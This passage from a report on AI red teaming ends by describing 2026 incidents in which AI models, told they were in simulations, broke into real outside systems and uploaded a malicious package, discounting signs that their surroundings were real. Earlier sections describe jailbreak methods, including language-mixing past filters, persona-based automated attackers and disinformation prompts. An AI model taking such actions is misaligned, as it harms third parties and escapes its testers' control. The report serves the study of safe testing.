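The perfect scores in the last two rows come from very few attempts. The researchers' templates already included five of the six strategies, all except pushing for harsher language, so the table gives little evidence of what the participants would have invented on their own.

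Participants contributed more to the content of the attacks. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. This participant had the model play such a parent, gossiping to a friend after interviewing a tutor from a regional university. Others drew on blind dates and job interviews.

Participants also objected to replies that an outsider might have considered acceptable. In 27 cases, the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Some replies advised graduates to overcome discrimination through their own efforts. Participants consistently considered this advice harmful because it treated a social problem as a personal one.

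However, the study had no comparison group of people who had not experienced the stereotype. Participants said such people could not ask equally searching questions, but the researchers left testing this to future work. Participants also scored their own attempts. The study shows that people without AI expertise can draw prejudice out of a chatbot in under an hour, but not that they were better at this than anyone else would have been.

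#### What it cost them

The participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The researchers reported most changes as Cohen's *d*, which here is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

Distress (1.08) and negative feelings (1.00) rose sharply. Participants became more conscious of the stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group's standing (0.47). Their personal self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. Some took the chatbot's insults as a sign of what other people secretly thought, because it had learned from so much human writing.

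The evidence of benefits comes from the interviews, not the questionnaires. Participants described pride in a successful attack, more caution about AI, and a sense that they were protecting people like themselves. One expressed mixed feelings, saying, "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry." Fourteen participants said that 45 minutes was too short.

The researchers had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the distress came from being the target of the stereotype and how much from reading unpleasant material in general. They also turned away seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma, so the effects might be worse in a less carefully chosen group. They did not follow up later to see how long the effects lasted. An organiser who recruits people to attack stereotypes about themselves is asking them to accept a known risk of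 short-term distress for a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

### Testers from different places

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, compared two differently recruited groups of people testing image generators. They worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, deliberately choosing cities outside the main centres. Their 524 testers submitted 26,139 images that they considered harmful, each with the prompt that produced it. The researchers compared these with the results of Adversarial Nibbler, an open online contest that used the same interface. An estimated 57 per cent of its participants came from North America.

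Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections. This small overlap does not by itself show that local testers find different things, because people rarely type exactly the same sentence, and two groups from the same town might overlap just as little. A large part of the contest's most distinctive material also came from one person.

Other comparisons gave mixed results. The local testers in each region used between 25 and 55 languages, compared with 21 in the contest. Their cultural references also covered a wider range of subjects, with more about food, places, ritual and law, while the contest's leaned heavily towards art. But only 58 per cent of the local testers' prompts referred to something specific to a culture, compared with 74 per cent in the contest.

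The failures themselves are more persuasive evidence that testers' backgrounds affect what they find. Testers in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because of cats' association with witchcraft. A tester in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders respectfully and expected them to touch the elders' feet, but the model drew a handshake. In Punjab, a model drew the goddess Saraswati with a guitar instead of her traditional instrument, the veena. A tester unfamiliar with these cultures could have produced all three pictures and seen nothing wrong with them.

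The local testers had also attended workshops on AI safety, and every week the researchers had supervisors encourage them to draw on their surroundings and experience. These instructions may explain part of the difference. Nobody showed the same images to people from elsewhere, which would have been a simple way to check who recognised the problems.

Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether prompts that mix English with a local language get past safety filters. One filter, ShieldGemma, missed 39 per cent of the mixed prompts that it flagged after the researchers translated them fully into English. It also flagged some mixed prompts but missed their English translations. A second filter classified 5.3 per cent of all prompts as safe only when mixed, and 5.0 per cent as safe only in English. Mixing languages seems to make the second filter less consistent but hardly more permissive.

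### Testers who speak the language

Singapore's government has run a larger test across languages. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two rounds that the Infocomm Media Development Authority organised with Humane Intelligence. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, came to Singapore to test four language models for stereotypes. They worked in English and a regional language, under instructions to behave like ordinary users and avoid tricks. Trained raters accepted 1,335 of their 2,209 submissions. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online, and raters accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions.

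In the first round, 86.1 per cent of successes took a single message. The scoring partly explains this, since a success in one message earned three points and a success in three messages earned one. Flattering questions worked particularly well. A model was more likely to answer when asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people than when asked which had the ugliest.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the successes, which IMDA takes as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. It acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the result, since a Thai sociologist, for example, can probably phrase a loaded question more subtly in Thai. Because the figure is a share of successes rather than a success rate, it also depends partly on how much testers tried in each language.

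IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the challenge's second edition, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leaked data. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, the organisers again found that weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages.

#### When a model does not understand the attack

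*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) avoided one of Singapore's difficulties by using the same requests in every language. The researchers wrote or adapted 400 harmful prompts in English, with Nigerian institutions and ethnic groups in mind, and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Six older models answered all 1,200 prompts. Two native speakers per language reviewed a 30 per cent sample of the answers, judging whether each was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

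The table gives results for three of the models in English and Yoruba.

| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| | Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| Qwen3 32B | English | 34% | 13% | 99% |
| | Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
| | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |

GPT-4o mini almost stopped refusing in Yoruba, and its harmful answers more than doubled. Qwen3 was the safest of the six models in Yoruba by the usual measure, with harmful answers to only 1 per cent of prompts, but it had understood hardly any of them. Other models with poor Yoruba repeated the prompt or produced unrelated stock phrases. Someone who counted only harmful replies would mistake poor Yoruba for safety, and a later version that understood the language better might be dangerous.

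Models understood Pidgin better than Yoruba in almost every case, because Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, but this did not make them safer. Qwen3 gave harmful answers 13 per cent of the time in English and 28 per cent in Pidgin, and the larger of two Llama models went from 16 to 31 per cent. Prompts about cultural stereotypes succeeded most often in Pidgin, at 44 per cent across all six models.

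The measure of understanding has a flaw. It implies that GPT-4o mini understood half the English prompts but 72 per cent of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. In English, the share of prompts it refused and the share raters said it understood add up to almost 100 per cent, so the raters may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. They clearly did not do this for Gemini. The finding about Qwen3 is safer because the model hardly ever refused in Yoruba.

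This is the clearest case in which a test needs particular people. Nobody can judge a Yoruba answer without understanding Yoruba, and Anyanwu and colleagues consider automated judges unreliable in languages those judges handle badly. But the study compared languages, not testers. Its attacks began in English, Google Translate drafted the Yoruba versions, and a native linguist corrected them.

### Whose worries come first

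Noticing a problem achieves little if the organisation considers it unimportant. Singapore's challenge offers some evidence on how importance is judged, because the experts voted beforehand on which kinds of prejudice mattered most in their countries. Their discussion drew on an American test with nine categories of bias, including race, religion and disability.

The experts' choices differed considerably from the American categories. Prejudice against people from a particular region, which is not one of those categories, came in the top three in China, Indonesia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Indian experts put caste first. Vietnamese experts pointed to prejudice against the young, in a society that tends to consider older people wiser. The organisers then used these discussions to design the challenges, including an open category for prejudices specific to one country. Testers from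 one country or one company would probably have produced a narrower list.

Local panels also overlook some groups. Neither disability nor sexual orientation ranked in the top three in any of the nine countries, although Indonesian experts described hostile stereotypes of gay people there. A panel chosen to represent a country may include few members of the groups that most people in that country overlook, and adding more nationalities does not solve this.

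Minority views can also disappear when several raters have to agree on a label, as Facebook's researchers warned in 2020. Weidinger and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping every rating and matching the third rater as well.

After the test, the developer decides what to repair. None of these researchers tracked whether companies fixed problems sooner when a diverse team reported them, or when the reporter belonged to the group affected. OpenAI makes the final decision on what is acceptable. Microsoft's gifts to laboratories on six continents may alert it to new concerns, but they give the laboratories no say over repairs.

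### Can a machine supply the variety?

Recruiting testers in nine countries is slow and expensive, and IMDA is already looking for ways to automate its challenge. One cheap alternative is to prompt a language model to adopt different personas.

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added invented characters to an existing automated attacker that rewrites harmful prompts in different styles. Some were experts in manipulation, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, including a yoga instructor and a stay-at-home mother. In another version, the program generated a new character and kept it if it suited the prompt at least as well as the previous one. Each version produced 2,000 prompts. The diversity score in this table is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

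| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| No character | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Experts invented by the program | 23% | 0.62 |
| Users invented by the program | 15% | 0.67 |

Every persona raised the success rate, but using only one, whether an expert or an ordinary user, made the prompts more alike. Creating new personas during the process restored the variety. However, the variety scores measure differences in wording, and differently worded prompts can all expose the same weakness. GPT-4o also wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, so a single blind spot could easily affect all three steps.

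No actual mothers or yoga instructors took part. Words such as "homemade" and the phrase "mom discreetly" were typical of the mother character's successful prompts, which suggests that the model was relying on a stereotype. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their characters fall far short of real expertise and lived experience. A model asked to play a graduate of a regional Korean university would have to rely on its training data about such people. It might repeat well-known insults convincingly but fail to identify which remarks hurt.

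In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) drew on local knowledge already in writing. They collected 9,815 English, Spanish and Hindi articles in which fact-checkers in the United States and India had rejected false claims. A program grouped related claims into 501 narratives and mapped the people, places and events in each. A language model then used each map to write a request for disinformation, which the researchers tested on four models.

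GPT-4o complied with about 90 per cent of these requests on average, compared with 69 per cent when the attacking model had only one false claim to work from. Most of the increase came from grouping the claims. The 90 per cent figure probably overstates GPT-4o's weakness, because GPT-4o also wrote the requests, so they had already passed its safeguards once.

The maps help explain why location matters. The researchers listed the five people who appeared most often in each country's narratives, and the American and Indian lists had no names in common. Within each country, the lists for different languages overlapped heavily. Even a perfect Hindi translation of American disinformation would therefore have been a poor test for India.

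This method can turn local knowledge into attacks much faster than a person could, but local people still have to supply the knowledge. Cuevas and colleagues relied on fact-checkers to find the claims and on researchers who knew each country to review the attacks, including one who had spent more than a decade checking facts in India. The supply of articles was also uneven, with 3,337 in English from India but only 646 in Spanish from the United States. The method would leave out any community that no fact-checker covers and any false story too new to have been checked.

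### When a different tester helps a team

A team may gain from a tester who looks weaker when assessed individually. Suppose a chatbot has five types of failure. Tester X has a 0.5 chance of finding each of the first four, but only a 0.02 chance of finding the fifth. Tester Y has a 0.3 chance of finding each of the first four and a 0.5 chance of finding the fifth. Working alone, X finds 2.02 types on average and Y finds 1.7, so a manager who ranks them individually will hire people like X.

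A team misses a type only if every member misses it. If the testers work independently, four people like X have a 0.5⁴ chance (about 6 per cent) of missing each of the first four types, and a 0.98⁴ chance (about 92 per cent) of missing the fifth. The average number of types a team finds is the sum of its chances of finding each one.

| Team | First four types | Fifth type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
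| Four X | 3.75 | 0.08 | 3.83 |
| Three X and one Y | 3.65 | 0.53 | 4.18 |
| Three X and one Y whose chance on the fifth is 0.05 | 3.65 | 0.11 | 3.76 |

When Y replaces one X, the team loses very little on the first four types of failure, because the other three testers usually find them anyway. It gains much more on the fifth. But in the last row, the team does worse after the replacement, even though Y still differs from X and is still better at finding the fifth type. For the two teams to perform equally well, Y's chance of finding the fifth type has to be about 0.13.

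Diversity among testers therefore helps only when it exposes failures that the rest of the team would miss. A Yoruba speaker adds a lot to a team testing a chatbot for Nigeria if nobody else can read its Yoruba answers, but may add nothing when testing the same chatbot's arithmetic in English. The in-group attackers in *STAR* resemble the speaker testing arithmetic, at least once the instructions had told everyone what to look for.

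This simplified example counts every type of failure equally, although the fifth might be trivial or catastrophic. It also treats the testers as independent, but four people with similar backgrounds probably try similar things and would find fewer than 3.83 types between them, which strengthens the case for Y. Finally, it assumes that whoever reads the reports recognises every failure in them. If Y provokes the fifth type and someone like X marks the reply as harmless, the team gains nothing from hiring Y.

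## Who is allowed to test: access, law and credentials

Even a knowledgeable tester needs access to the model. For their November 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. None of the companies replied, and the researchers left those models out.

Four of the nine authors worked at Google, which also supported the research, and the team had authorised access to one family of closed models. For their main experiment, though, they used only models with downloadable weights and licences that allow adversarial testing. They ran the largest of these in a compressed form, which they warn may have weakened its safeguards. So the missing replies limit what the study can show about the products most people use.

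### What stands in the way

A company's usage policy normally forbids the output that a red teamer is trying to get. Anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company may close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the case it describes, an artist was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or refunds, and the lost fees can soon add up to hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

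Researchers who lose an account may also lose the means to do their other work. Longpre and colleagues argue that this risk leads people to study milder problems or share findings only with friends. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who had already given up. They also withhold the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved. Readers can be fairly sure that suspensions happened, but not of how often they did.

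A company's invitation gives researchers permission to test, but relying on invitations creates other problems. Researchers who applied to company access programmes sometimes heard nothing, and many believed that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Those who are accepted may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, as members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network did.

Access to a model with fewer safeguards is even harder to get. CSET suggests that any test of a model's safeguards should include an unguarded version, so that testers can compare the two. Developers have reason to restrict that version, since it would help a criminal as readily as a researcher. Gray Swan vets the people in its private contests. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it invited cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations to apply for access, and gave the public the same underlying model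 with stronger safeguards. Skilled individuals outside such organisations have little chance of passing this kind of check.

Cost also limits who can test. Anyone with the hardware can test a downloadable model without asking permission. Feffer and colleagues chose their attacking model partly because it fitted on a single graphics card. Testing a closed model requires no special hardware, but testers usually pay for each request and cannot inspect the model's internals.

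### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test released models in good faith. The first is not to sue them, known as a legal safe harbour. In the United States, a company could otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. OpenAI has already alleged that the *New York Times*'s research into its model amounted to hacking, after the newspaper sued it over copyright.

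The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects the tester's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, let anyone it suspended appeal, and restore accounts it had wrongly closed. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, testers would stay within the agreed scope, respect users' privacy and report what they found promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law.

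Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals who misuse a model could not claim the protection by calling themselves researchers, because it depends on what people do, judged afterwards. They also insist that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed the company to decide alone.

Judging conduct afterwards works better for lawsuits than for suspensions. A court can take months to decide whether someone acted in good faith, but a company that sees an account collecting instructions for a weapon has to act at once. Longpre and colleagues offer two solutions to this problem. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could keep control of access but run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review. The first would spread the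 work of vetting, although a company might choose only a few friendly partners. The second would still leave a researcher locked out during the appeal.

Neither promise protects anyone from prosecution. Generating sexual images of children, for example, can be a crime whatever the purpose, and only a government can make an exception.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also backed the idea, arguing that outside testers are more numerous and varied than any company's team and have no commercial ties to the developer. Testers lose this independence when the developer selects and pays them.

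### Where to report a flaw

Testers who have permission still have to decide what to do with their results. Different models often share a weakness, so telling one developer may not be enough. Sinha and colleagues give the example of researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

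In 2025 Longpre and a larger group called for a common system of disclosure in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. In Majumdar and colleagues' summary of the proposal, testers would follow shared rules and fill in a standard report. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected, using tags that companies and agencies could subscribe to. For instance, Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to anything that affects cybersecurity. Good-faith testers would have safe harbour protection.

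The existing system was far from this. In a follow-up paper, *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting channels and consulted 49 experts from developers, security organisations and universities. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The table shows some of what someone making a report would find.

| Channel | Covers | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields |
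|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's systems | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI reward programme | Google's systems | Vulnerabilities | No | 8 to 9 |
| OpenAI's content form | OpenAI's systems | Safety incidents | No | 6 to 9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's systems | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any system | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 13 |
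| AI Incident Database | Any system | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | 7 |

A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models may have to fill in three different forms. The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Only one of the 12 reporting channels gave guidance on sexual images of children, although sending such an image as evidence may be illegal.

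Their form, also called FLARE-AI, is free and has six required fields. It produces one report that the tester can send to several developers, security agencies and databases. The researchers consulted staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and some organisations that helped design the form have committed to receiving reports. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

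### What companies have agreed to

OpenAI acted first. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety as well as security research, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from February 2025, reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. The same people wrote the proposal and the brief, which repeats their 2024 assessment, so it does not show whether company policies had changed by February 2025.

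Companies have been more willing to accept reports about security than about what their models write. Google's reward programme covers only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it recognises, and it sends complaints about content elsewhere. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it said that model safety problems fit such a programme badly because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. That is a reasonable argument against paying a bounty for every jailbreak, since there are many and few can be fixed for good, but not against letting people look for them. Anthropic took a middle course in August 2024 by inviting selected testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden subjects, and offering up to $15,000 for each.

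In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it authorise testing of their AI systems and offer testers legal protection. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne modelled it partly on a 2022 policy under which the US Department of Justice stopped seeking charges for good-faith security research. The new framework also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour, which the older protections mostly left out. Adoption is voluntary, so testers are protected only when they test the systems of organisations that have adopted it.

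People may also disagree about what counts as good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guide to its older policy for security research, says to look to common best practice when a case is disputed. Computer security has decades of such practice, but participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 agreed that AI red teaming had no best practices.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that companies could, without waiting for a law, publish explicit permission to test on their websites, provide channels for reporting a wide range of harms, and promise not to retaliate against testers who find problems. Like the 2024 proposal, it would not protect anyone who broke the conditions.

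### Testers with government backing

Two government bodies get access to models that most outsiders can't get. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American equivalent, CAISI, is part of NIST. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and took its present name in June 2025. Both were set up to test models by agreement, without a legal power to demand access.

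These agreements have produced results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined them with an attack on the model itself could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute tested the product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. For this work OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards and a model without the usual refusals, access that an ordinary researcher would be very unlikely to get.

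Government testers have no product to sell and can handle secret information about weapons. But they depend on the companies' goodwill, and the public mostly learns what the companies and governments choose to release. Public disclosure has also been a problem with a newer American process for reviewing the most capable models before wide release. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the White House outlined the process to a handful of technology companies but did not publish the details. Advocacy groups demanded the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework.

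### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail what outside testers should get. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The parts about testing apply only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

Signatories agree to test such a model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The company can also skip it after searching properly and finding nobody suitable, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

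The code also covers testing after release. Signatories should give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing them. They may not retaliate against the evaluators, legally or technically, for good-faith testing or for publishing the results. They also may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

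This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but for a smaller group. It protects only evaluators whom the company has accepted, so it doesn't cover a stranger who finds a flaw from an ordinary account. The requirement for experience could also favour established testing firms over people who know a subject or a community well. It binds only companies that sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

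### A licence or a place on a register

In the United States, the debate has moved from whether outsiders should test the most powerful models to who should approve those outsiders. California and New York already require large developers to publish information about their safety testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, released in June 2026, proposed a federal law that would also require them to use at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to Quartz (2026), the requirement would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

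On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, without needing a licence, and test each developer's models periodically. Developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of the end of the assessment.

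CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) puts the threshold for blocking a model at a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's June framework had included a fourth danger, AI that speeds up AI development. An evaluator who found that a model gave dangerous medical advice or treated two ethnic groups differently would have no duty to report it within 72 hours.

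Safety advocates reacted angrily. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on overriding state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

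Most of this criticism was about the government's power to block a model, but the rules for evaluators deserve as much attention. A ban on paying for good results does not stop a developer from choosing a more lenient evaluator next year. Testers at Chinese outsourcing firms described informal pressure to go easy on the client. A licence could help if the licensing body checked evaluators' work and could bar those who did poor work. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which does this for the firms that audit listed American companies. Those firms also register with the board, so a register can be strict if the body running it has enough power.

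Licensing is hard in practice, though, because an examiner needs an agreed standard. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that third-party audits would depend on methods that do not yet exist. If the government issued licences now, it would probably end up rewarding whatever is easy to check, such as a security qualification or a long list of clients. Small groups that specialize in one language or one kind of patient would find it hard to qualify. Registration would let these groups test, but it would also admit incompetent firms.

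Congress does not appear to have settled the matter by early December 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte and Trahan's earlier Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a discussion draft meant to invite comments. In September, people interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought that only a Senate bill then in preparation had a chance of passing before 2027.

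### Certificates and courses

Companies have begun offering AI red-teaming courses and credentials before there is an official standard. Hack The Box, which teaches hacking, built a course with Google. Microsoft put a free introductory course online in 2025. Learn Prompting, founded by HackAPrompt's lead organiser, sells a credential called AI Red Teaming Professional, and Gray Swan's relaunched site also offers certificates.

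A practical examination can show that someone knows the common attacks and can carry them out. It may go out of date quickly, because developers train new models to resist the attacks that worked on old ones. It is also weak evidence that someone who passes would recognise a bad answer about medicine or a slur in Yoruba.

Employers have often looked at things other than certificates. Mercor has looked at work experience, OpenAI at knowledge of a subject, and Gray Swan at success in its contests. Nobody seems to have counted how many job ads ask for a certificate, so it is unclear whether having one improves an applicant's chances.

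### Joining computer security

The field could also borrow an existing standard. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of computer-security red teaming and adopt its rules. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer-security ones. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing terms with the owner beforehand or scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses. A real attacker would go through the model or the software, whichever was easier. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent supports their argument, since the attack needed both ordinary software flaws and a way to mislead the model.

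They most want to borrow the rules of engagement, which a red team and its host agree on before a test. These specify what the team may attack, which kind of attacker it should imitate, and when it can publish. The host offers legal protection and keeps the team informed about repairs. The team stays within the agreed limits and makes a fair case for how serious each flaw is. A tester with such an agreement would not have to guess whether the company will suspend their account.

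Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think AI is so different from other software that it needs separate disclosure centres and bounties. These researchers also think that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't distinguish between AI and other software. This argument is convincing for theft and hijacking, but less so for a chatbot that gives bad advice to an honest user, because no attacker is involved.

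Majumdar and colleagues also want to learn from computer security, but they would build the team differently. Engineers would look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts would look for conflicts with the law, ethicists would examine its values, and specialists in the field would judge its likely effects. Legal and management staff can take part too. The team would start before anyone wrote code, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, release and maintenance until the system is retired.

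Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to decide which patients a doctor should see first. A security team would check whether hidden text in a referral letter could move someone up the queue. A mixed team might also ask whether a tired nurse would overrule the chatbot when it was wrong, and who would notice if its advice got worse after a year. Testing the finished model through a chat window would not answer the mixed team's two additional questions. Schwartz and colleagues would add field testing, which can show how often the failures red teamers find occur in normal use.

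The two camps agree that testing a model on its own is too narrow, and neither has run a trial to show that its kind of team finds more. Sinha and colleagues tell security teams to consult psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists when a test covers those experts' fields. But a consultant comes in only after somebody else has thought of the risk. Mixed teams avoid that weakness but take considerable staff and time. Majumdar and colleagues concede that security methods may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour is partly random.

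### When a test reaches the real world

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for security training for at least some red teaming. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the tests had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

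Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, attributed the incidents to both the set-up and the models' behaviour. The models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly, although the company found no attempt to hide their actions. British government testers reported a separate incident. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

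A careless tester of a 2022 chatbot could do little more than produce unpleasant text, but a mistake in testing an agent can now harm a company that doesn't know about the test. Preventing this takes conventional security skills. Someone has to isolate the test network, check that the isolation works, watch the traffic and be ready to stop the model, even if the model has been told that nothing in the test is real.

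These tests were of models from some of the best-resourced developers in the world, so credentials alone would not have prevented the mistakes. The incidents also don't show that every tester needs to be a security engineer, because an organiser can put trained people in charge of the test environment and still let a midwife or a linguist decide what to try inside it.

The safe harbour has a gap because an AI developer can promise not to sue a tester, but cannot make that promise for a third company whose server the model enters. Under the 2024 proposal, the developer would at most make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.
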